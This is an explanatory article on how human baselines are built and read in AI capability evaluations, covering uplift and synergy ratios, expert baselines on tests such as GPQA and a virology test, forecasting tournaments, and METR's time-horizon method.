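# Human baselines in AI capability evaluations: how to build them and what they show

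## What a human baseline is and which comparisons it allows

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's result on the same task. Baselines are used in AI capability evaluations, the tests that developers, governments and independent groups run to find out what an AI system can do. The people measured may be members of the public, working professionals or leading specialists, and they may work from memory, with a web browser or with an AI system. Claims that a system has reached "human level", could take over a kind of work or would help somebody build a weapon each rest on a different comparison with people.

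An AI's score means little without a human score to compare it with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of experiments on people working with AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment that used the same design for several classification tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when classifying images of birds. People working without the AI scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, so the same AI score was far above human performance on one task and clearly below it on the other.

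The choice of people matters as much as the choice of task. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that "human-level" claims depend on both the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and the people who took it, often graduate students or collaborators who were easy to recruit. They still want people to be the reference. Policymakers and the public roughly know what people can and cannot do, and nobody can judge whether AI could automate a task without knowing how people perform it.

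### Baselines and control conditions

Researchers often use "baseline" for two different things. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the two groups. The group without AI is the control condition. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, uses "control condition" only for the comparison group inside one study, used to isolate the effect of the AI. It uses "baseline" to mean a reference point for judging the size of a result across studies or over time, and "human baseline" to mean one based on what people can currently do or how they currently work.

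The same group can serve as both a control group and a human baseline, but it doesn't have to. If a trial bars its control group from using AI in an occupation where most people use it every day, it may give a clean estimate of the effect of AI access. But the control group's score won't describe how the work is currently done, so it would be a poor baseline for judging whether a new system outperforms current practice. Conversely, fifty chemists who take an exam provide a human baseline for an AI system that takes the same exam, even though there is no experiment or control condition.

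A control condition also always depends on what technology already exists. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the control group to basic web search, while others give it alternative software or access to human experts. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures what it adds to autocomplete. A report that "AI raised performance by a third" is incomplete unless it states what the control group could use.

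Human baselines also go out of date as people change how they work. Researchers who keep an old baseline compare new systems with a way of working that people have abandoned, but renewing it every year makes each change look small and can hide a large cumulative one. They can remedy this by publishing the underlying scores along with the comparison, so that later readers can choose their own reference point.

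### Who does the task, and with what help

People can attempt a task under three conditions. An unaided baseline comes from people relying on their own knowledge, without search, software or AI. A tool-assisted baseline comes from people using the ordinary tools for the work, such as web search and software, but no generative AI. An AI-assisted baseline comes from people who may use a specified AI system for all or a specified part of the task. In a fourth condition, AI alone, the system does the task without human help during the run.

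Allowing tools can change what a test measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognition, gives the example of questions about historical events. If a system can search the internet for the answers, the questions test its ability to search rather than its memory for history. The paper therefore recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. This rule works well for comparing abilities but less well for questions about jobs, because translators normally have dictionaries at work, even if the AI being tested does not.

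Giving the people in a human baseline access to AI can reverse the result of the comparison. A system may well outperform an expert who has only a web browser but do worse than the same expert using an AI model from the previous year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI.

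A human baseline also depends on who the participants are. Combining three working conditions with three levels of skill (novice, typical professional, top expert) gives nine possible baselines, and "better than humans" could refer to any of them. To measure general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage that the system outperforms. A system above the median on every faculty matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it. They warn, however, that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

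Such a sample is of little use for specialised work. Most adults would score close to zero on a problem in virology, so a mediocre system would land in the 99th percentile. Romero and colleagues try to solve this by grading tasks by how rare success is. If p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task, the task's level is −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Because nobody has tested the world's population, they use a language model to extrapolate from the people who did take a test. They checked this method by predicting the results of whole samples from subgroups, and the best versions had low errors, but the extrapolation from those samples to all of humanity remains an estimate.

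### Replacing people, helping people, adding to risk

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether AI can do a task instead of a person from how much better a person does the task with AI. The first question has had most of the attention because machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this steers developers towards replacing workers. One can doubt that economic claim and still accept their narrower point that tests of AI alone and tests of people with AI measure different things. They would use tests of AI alone for cheap screening and reserve trials with real participants, which are slow and expensive, mainly for systems close to deployment.

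Assessing misuse risk also means studying people with AI, by comparing what a malicious person could do with the system to what that person could already do without it. Anthropic's essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares the company's Claude models with experts to assess their knowledge, and with the internet, the most accessible alternative, to assess their usefulness. Outscoring experts on a quiz is evidence of a model's capability, but showing that it adds risk requires evidence that people get further with it than with a search engine.

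Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn these comparisons into two ratios. They ask every misuse study to measure at least three things: people without AI (H), the AI alone (AI), and people with AI (HAI). Uplift is then

U = HAI / H

and synergy is

S = HAI / max(H, AI).

U compares people with AI to people without it. S compares people with AI to whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, so a value above 1 means the combination beats both. The study's H condition allows web search and other common tools, so it is a tool-assisted baseline despite its label, "human alone". The AI-alone condition guards against crediting collaboration when the person merely passed on the AI's answer.

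Uplift can be negative, so *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". In one trial that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues list, 15 teams planned hypothetical bioweapons attacks and U was 0.94, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The hotel reviews and the birds show how far uplift (U) and synergy (S) can diverge. With AI advice, people's accuracy on the reviews rose from 55% to 69%, an uplift of 1.25, but the AI alone scored 73%, so synergy was 0.95. On the birds, accuracy rose from 81% to 90%, for an uplift and a synergy of 1.11 each. Uplift was larger on the reviews, even though people would have scored higher there by submitting the AI's answers unchanged. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found uplift without synergy, on average.

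### An invented example

The following success rates are invented. They describe one difficult technical task, with different people working under different conditions.

| Working condition | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | not measured | 20% |
| With web search | 10% | 30% |
| With web search and AI | 35% | 50% |

The AI alone succeeds 45% of the time. Six headlines follow from these numbers, all of them arithmetically correct.

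The figure "2.25 times the expert" compares the AI's 45% success rate with the 20% rate of experts working from memory. It is relevant to whether the AI could replace an expert who had to work that way, which few jobs require. "1.5 times the expert" is more useful for judging replacement because it compares the AI with experts who have the ordinary tools of the work and succeed 30% of the time. An employer can't use either figure to decide whether to replace experts who already use AI, since those experts succeed 50% of the time, more often than the AI alone.

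"3.5-fold novice uplift" is the novices' 35% success rate with the AI divided by their 10% rate with a search engine. If the task is a step towards a weapon, this ratio measures the added risk. "1.67-fold expert uplift" is the experts' 50% rate with the AI divided by their 30% rate with web search, and it shows whether the AI helps professionals. Dividing by their unaided rate of 20% instead would give 2.5, which would wrongly attribute web search's contribution to the AI.

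Synergy measures whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. For the novices it is 35 / 45, or 0.78, so these novices make the results worse. For the experts it is 50 / 45, or 1.11, so keeping an expert involved is better than full replacement, at least where the extra successes are worth the expert's time.

Ratios also don't show the scores behind them. Novices who went from 0.2% to 0.7% would have the same 3.5-fold uplift as novices who went from 10% to 35%, but a safety team should worry far more about the second group. The maximum score also limits how large the ratio can be. With a baseline of 30% and a maximum score of 100%, no AI could give the experts an uplift above 3.33.

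This has caused confusion in practice. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the threshold for "significant additional risk" in a bioweapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set the threshold at five times an internet-only baseline of 25%, which implies a score of 125%. This is possible only if the marking scale runs past 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range. Anthropic had also reported a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg could reconstruct only by dividing the gap between the groups by the assisted group's score. By that definition, the uplift for the invented novices is 0.71, compared with 3.5 as a ratio and 25 percentage points as a difference.

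Vaccaro and colleagues argue in their 2026 framework that the ratio is easy to grasp and to compare across tasks because it has no units. But ratios are less comparable than they look, because they depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The novices' failure rate falls from 90% to 65% and the experts' from 70% to 50%. Both are reductions of about 28% to 29%, so the large difference in uplift almost disappears. This example suggests why *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers always report effects in their original units, with standardised measures and confidence intervals beside them.

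When H is zero, U is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat it as infinite and call this a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has made an incapable person capable. The flag is a reasonable alarm, but it is the same whether success rises from zero to 1% or to 90%. A measured zero may also be due to chance in a small sample. If none of 20 novices succeeds, their true success rate could still be about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). An assisted rate of 35% would then mean an uplift of 2.5 rather than an infinite one.

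### Three kinds of validity

How well any of these figures supports a conclusion depends on the study's validity. A study has construct validity if it measures what its conclusion is about. If the invented task were a written test on laboratory methods, the 35% figure would describe novices' answers, and a claim about what they could do in a laboratory would need further support. Paskov and colleagues also treat badly chosen control conditions as a problem of construct validity. For example, a trial that denies its control group web access cannot measure what AI adds for people who have it.

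Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that access to AI, rather than something else, caused the difference in results. Random assignment removes many rival explanations, such as more motivated people choosing to use AI, but it does not stop the control group from cheating. If one in five of the novices restricted to web search had secretly used the AI and succeeded as often as the AI group, the control score would rise from 10% to 15% and the measured uplift would fall from 3.5 to 2.3. A comparison between experts and the AI alone involves no random assignment, but it does need the same questions, instructions and marking for both sides.

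External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. It is a pressing problem in this field because models change quickly and their users become more skilled.

Strength in one kind of validity cannot make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines* says that a perfectly randomised trial with a poor outcome measure gives "a credible answer to the wrong question". Its template for a well-scoped claim requires the population, the task, the form of AI access, the effect size and its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. For the invented novices, the claim would be that among these novices, on this task, access to this AI system raised the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with web search alone, over the period of the study. It would also need a confidence interval and a warning that other tasks, other people and later models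 need their own evidence.

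## Expert baselines on tests with known answers

Much of the evidence that AI systems match or outdo specialists comes from tests with an answer key. Researchers pay people, known as baseliners, to take the same test as the AI system, and mark both sets of answers against the same key. The human score depends on who takes the test, which questions they get, what resources they may use and how their answers are marked. Some of these choices can change the score by ten percentage points or more.

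### Who counts as an expert

The best-known case is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists who held or were studying for a doctorate in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would yield 25%. The researchers needed this second baseline to tell whether the test required expertise or only time and a search engine.

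The expert baseline on GPQA is less firm than its frequent use in AI announcements suggests. Experts scored 65%, or 74% if clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect are discounted. Developers usually report results on a subset called Diamond, which keeps questions that the expert validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Selecting questions this way raises the validators' score on Diamond, so that score is not a fair baseline. In 2024 OpenAI recruited new experts with doctorates, who scored about 70% on Diamond. The best system built on GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and OpenAI's o1 model passed the new experts within a year.

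A doctorate is easy to check but is weak evidence that someone knows the subject of a particular test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that "expert" could describe someone whose expertise has little bearing on the threat in question. They also want developers to disclose recruitment that may bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group.

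Some fields allow a better criterion because they record who has been right, though few sciences keep such a record. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with a group of "Pro" forecasters, whom it selects for their record of accurate predictions and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

### Matching people to questions

A virologist who studies one family of viruses may do badly on questions about another, so the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, gave each expert questions tailored to their own sub-field. The questions deal with practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment has failed. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

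Matching makes this a demanding comparison, because the AI faces each specialist on home ground. It also means that the 22.1% describes no individual: a single virologist who sat the whole test would probably score lower. Had the researchers handed out questions at random, the AI's lead would likely have looked larger for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. (Trials have since used the same test to find out what AI adds for novices.)

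When developers use only part of a test, they need an expert score for the same part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, uses a 279-question version of the virology test but leaves out the 172 questions that require images. It reports an expert score of 21.1% on the remaining 107. That is close to the experts' score on the full test, but the gap could have been larger, because reading a photograph of a cell culture and choosing a reagent are different skills.

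Matching experts to questions well is difficult across a whole science. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had one group of experts write 405 questions about the outcomes of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and a separate group answer them. They report matching the second group to 33 subfields so that everyone answered within their area of active research. But their list of specialisms includes zoology under optics, particle physics and quantum physics, and "digital technologies applied to education" under catalysis. The published percentages on the group's make-up fit 39 people (or a multiple of 39). If there were 39, only seven were physicists, and they could hardly have been active researchers in all nine of the test's physics subfields.

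The mix of questions also affects the baseline. The SciPredict experts averaged about 20%, but they scored 26.00% in physics, 23.15% in biology and only 8.82% in chemistry. Half the questions are in biology and a quarter in each of the other two subjects. If half had been in chemistry and a quarter in each of the others, the same experts would have averaged under 17%.

### Time, tools, information and pay

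Researchers work hard to get the best performance out of a model, using prompts, tools and repeated attempts. McCaslin and colleagues argue that people need comparable elicitation, meaning enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try. Tired or badly paid experts produce a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous and more ready to replace experts than it is.

STREAM illustrates good practice with an invented report in which 15 experts have eight hours each. They may use the internet and molecular modelling software but no AI, and they earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. Their pay would total $24,000 before bonuses. Building the questions costs far more. The SciPredict team spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on theirs.

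Web access is a problem when the answers are already online. Sehwag and colleagues took their experiments from papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data, and switched off web search for the models so that they couldn't look up the papers. A human expert with a browser could look them up, and the test would then measure how well the expert searches rather than how well they predict results.

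SciPredict also varied how much information the test-takers received. One condition gave them only the experimental set-up, the measurements and the question. The other added background knowledge that experts had compiled, mostly from earlier studies. The added background raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average (1.2 to 5.8, depending on the model). Most of the models had already learned most of these facts, yet nearly all did better with the full background than with only the facts they hadn't learned. Supplying a relevant fact evidently helps even when the model has already learned it. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually made them less accurate.

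A gain of 3 points is large relative to a score of 20%, and larger than many of the differences between models, so a comparison in which only one side has the background would be of little use. The human experts also answered under both conditions, first without the background and then with it, in a second round on the same questions. Unlike the models, the experts had longer to think about each question by the second round, so any improvement combines the effect of the background with the effect of a second look. Giving half the experts the background from the start would separate the two effects.

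### Marking and chance

Baseliners should face the same marking rules as the AI, but identical rules can still favour one side. The virology test gives credit only to candidates who pick out exactly the true statements from a list. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, independently, will get the whole set right only 24% of the time, so an average of 22.1% is compatible with quite a lot of knowledge. Guessing can raise scores instead. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of SciPredict, so a person who guessed on all of them and failed everything else would score roughly 10% to 13%, more than half the experts' average.

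Scores on written answers can depend on how much people habitually spell out. For one SciPredict question about dopamine and fear in mice, the marking guide lists seven findings, including that one of the interventions made no difference. A scientist might well leave out that null result as too obvious to mention, whereas language models tend to include everything.

How people enter their answers can also affect the comparison. On some of Metaculus's numerical questions, bots could use software to submit forecasts that put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores. People had to draw a probability curve by clicking on a screen. Metaculus considered this advantage unrelated to skill and changed the format of questions where it found the problem.

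The number of people and questions limits what a difference in scores can show. SciPredict's three human scores correspond exactly to 26 right out of 100 in physics, 47 out of 203 in biology and 9 out of 102 in chemistry. The totals sum to 405, which suggests that one expert answer counted for each question. If so, the experts got 82 right, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 24%. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, so the data can distinguish at most the very strongest and weakest models from the experts. For chemistry alone, the interval is about 5% to 16%. The real uncertainty is larger, because a few dozen people supplied all the answers and one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

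Adding experts makes a baseline more precise, but slowly. In the invented STREAM report, the 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Halving the interval's width would take about 60 experts and raise the basic pay to $96,000.

### What developers should report

STREAM covers how developers report a test, so a badly designed baseline can still satisfy it if the developer describes the baseline fully. For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for providing the minimum information and a full point for providing complete information. The criteria for baselines are as follows.

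| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications and field of expertise | How the developer recruited them, with any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics for human performance | Uncertainty, reasons for the statistics chosen, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, time they actually spent, and any problems |
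| If there is no baseline | A reason for leaving it out, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, and the merits and uncertainties of the alternative |

The information has to appear in the developer's own report on the model, even if someone else ran and published the baseline. This rule is sensible because a benchmark paper's "expert score" may come from different questions or conditions than the model's score, and few readers will check.

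McCaslin and colleagues accept two main justifications for having no human baseline. A baseline may be infeasible for legal, safety or cost reasons, or uninformative, for example because earlier models already score far above experts. Developers can then ask a panel of specialists what score would worry them or, if their model is not among the most capable, compare it with one that is. The second option is risky because if each new model only has to score little higher than the last, small gains can add up to dangerous capabilities across the field without any single comparison showing a worrying increase.

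### What "beats 94% of experts" means

The paper on the virology test reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists when compared with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. The average scores, 43.8% for o3 and 22.1% for the experts, could not have shown this. Ten experts who each score 22% have the same average as eight who score 5% and two who score 90%. A model at 44% would beat everyone in the first group but lose to two people in the second. Those two matter more than the average to anyone deciding whether to consult the model or a leading specialist.

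The percentage doesn't show the size of the lead, however. A model that beats 94% of experts may have outscored each of them by only one question. The percentage is also less precise than it sounds. If a model beats 47 of 50 experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts it would beat runs from 83% to 99%.

Luck also affects the remaining 6%. If every expert had exactly a 22% chance of answering any question correctly and each answered ten, about one in twenty would get five or more right by chance and finish above a model that scores 44%. The model would then "beat 95% of experts" even though none of them was better than it. When individual tests are short, evaluators can check whether the top scorers are really better than the model by giving them more questions.

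Neither kind of comparison measures whether test-takers know when they are right, either. Sehwag and colleagues had people and models rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right around 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Since the experts averaged 20% overall, the most feasible category can have included at most a quarter of the questions. A laboratory choosing which experiments to skip would still find the experts far more useful than a model with the same average, because it could act on the predictions they rated most feasible and ignore the rest.

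### Experts or a representative sample of adults

The representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose also yields a percentile, but it supports a different kind of claim. Scoring better than 94% of adults on a reasoning task supports a claim about general ability, while scoring better than 94% of virologists supports one about advice in virology and doesn't show how the system would cope with an unfamiliar board game. A developer who claims that a system has reached general human-level intelligence therefore needs a baseline of adults, and one who claims that it can troubleshoot a virus culture as well as a specialist needs a baseline of specialists.

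A representative sample must be large to support claims about the top of the human range. A system that outscores 99 out of 100 people could be anywhere above roughly the 95th percentile. If it outscores 990 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between the 98.2nd and 99.5th percentiles. Burnell and colleagues consider a stricter standard, under which the system must equal the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise as the sample grows, so a developer could make the standard easier to meet by testing fewer people.

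They also want the tasks kept private and checked by an independent party. Otherwise a system may do well because it has seen leaked questions, and its percentile would reflect an advantage the people never had.

### Individuals, teams and forecasting

The answers to forecasting questions become known only after people and AI systems have attempted them, so the answers cannot leak beforehand. Metaculus uses these questions in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting bots. The tournaments have two human baselines, the platform's community of forecasters and the Pros, who forecast around 100 of the questions in each tournament.

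The main comparison sets a team of ten Pros against a team of the ten best bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability that the bot team gave it and p is the probability that the Pro team gave it. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. An average of −20 corresponds to the bots putting about 18% less probability than the Pros, in relative terms, on what actually happened.

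The bot team averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, but by 2026 it had nearly closed the gap with the Pros. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported an average of −1.25 for spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. That interval is wide enough to allow a real lead for either side, so the result does not prove a tie. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the summer, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935).

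Pooling forecasts generally makes them more accurate because individual errors partly cancel out. Metaculus's community prediction, which combines the forecasts of everyone on the platform, has ranked among the top ten on its global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, ahead of almost all the individuals who contribute to it. A team is therefore a tougher baseline than a typical member. (Taking the best of several people's attempts is another way to raise the bar.)

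The result can depend on how the team is chosen. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, worse than the bot team's −1.25. Adding more bots eventually lowered the score, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus picked its ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros had not received, so luck on the shared questions gave no bot an advantage in the selection. The Pros still looked strong as individuals, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer.

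Even these individual scores come from people who could confer. In the spring tournament, the Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, and they had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The Pros also used AI. By mid-2025 they had AI tools that could speed up their research, though those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more. This use of AI means the Pro score is not a tool-assisted baseline, and it is not a proper AI-assisted baseline either, since the AI system isn't stated. The score reflects how good forecasters currently work, but it can't be used to compare the bots with people who forecast without AI.

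The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Cassi, one of the leading systems, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.41). ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets. On these, forecasters see the current market price, which is itself a pooled forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

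## Human completion times as a measure of AI ability on software tasks

Tests with answer keys measure how often people and AI systems are right. For work such as programming, researchers can also record how long people take, which puts a two-minute fix and a two-day project on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the 50% time horizon, which was developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) is expected to succeed half the time.

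Unusually, METR uses the human baseliners' times only to measure how hard each task is, not to test whether a model is faster or succeeds more often than they do. If the baseliners worked slowly, every model's time horizon is longer, even though the models' performance hasn't changed.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for errors.

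The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. In an analysis from March 2026, METR gives the formula for the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This equals 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β). The fitting procedure sets h and β separately for each model, so that the curve matches that model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Together, h and β determine the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

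Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 instead, the 50% horizon is still four hours, but the 80% horizon drops from one hour to 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability.

Many tasks belong to families of similar problems, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time.

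A time horizon is based on how long people take to complete tasks, not how long an AI works on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Stringing small jobs together does not lengthen a horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide the problems among themselves.

### The baseliners and the published horizons

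Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. The original suite consisted of 170 tasks, with 97 from HCAST, 66 that take people up to 30 seconds, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research tasks.

Witkin describes the HCAST sample in *Against the METR graph*, a severe critique. Across the whole collection of HCAST tasks, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts on its 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task.

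METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person to succeed also received their full hourly rate times that average.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models, five of which appear here.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
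|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

These figures predate a correction in March, when METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake and lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for them are often only guesses.

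In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and the best models were succeeding at most of its tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length.

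On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

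Timing people on tasks of that length is expensive. To get two successful attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialists' time even if every attempt succeeded. At HCAST's hourly rates, that would cost $160,000 to $320,000 before bonuses.

### Which human times count

If one baseliner finishes a task in one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean of their times is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. It also suits METR's formula, which uses the logarithm of time, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms.

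Suppose a third person worked for 8 hours and failed. METR leaves that attempt out, so the task still counts as 2 hours long. Counting the failure as an 8-hour completion would raise the task's length to the cube root of 1 × 4 × 8, or about 3.2 hours. Even that is a minimum, since the third person would have needed more than 8 hours to succeed.

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, discussed these choices in an account of the method's limitations for METR. He estimates that using the arithmetic mean would raise the average times by about 25%, and accepts that counting failed attempts would raise them too. METR left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. That is a fair reason to exclude some failures, but not to ignore the attempt of someone who struggled with a task for eight hours.

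Excluding failed attempts matters most for hard tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that baseliners could abandon a task that was going badly and that METR usually stopped them at eight hours. A task that takes people between one and ten hours would then have about the same measured length as one that takes them between one and a hundred, because only the quick attempts at either would count.

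For its longest tasks, though, METR often has no successful human times. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, only five had measured human times. Estimates can be rough. For the contributor's own task, METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. The estimate was based mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for their honesty but dislikes the incentive. A METR author replied that the organisation had already spent over $150,000 on baselines and would have liked them for every task.

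When the contributor excluded tasks with estimated completion times, the 2025 forecasts hardly changed, probably because the models of the time failed nearly all the longest tasks. Whether METR estimated one of those tasks at 10 hours or 18 therefore made little difference. The check is less reassuring for models that now succeed at such tasks.

Even the measured times are noisy. METR's March analysis found that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, as estimated from everyone who completed it. For expert estimates, the factor is about four. Under the same noise model, averaging three attempts would narrow a factor of three to about 1.8. Witkin correctly objects that METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty, and predicts that intervals for the human times would be enormous. The effect on the models' horizons is smaller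 because much of the noise averages out over many tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that carrying the uncertainty through the whole calculation widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of noise. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high by chance, which lengthens the estimated horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more noise, measuring the change in horizons and extrapolating backwards. This reduced the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

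The table below shows the effects of several defensible changes. The first comes from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the second from Kwa, and the rest from METR's March analysis.

| Change to the method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Use the arithmetic mean of successful times | Human times about 25% longer |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | Recent models' horizons 10% to 15% shorter |
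| Fit a different success curve | Recent models' horizons up to 35% shorter |
| Correct for noise in human times | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon 36% shorter |
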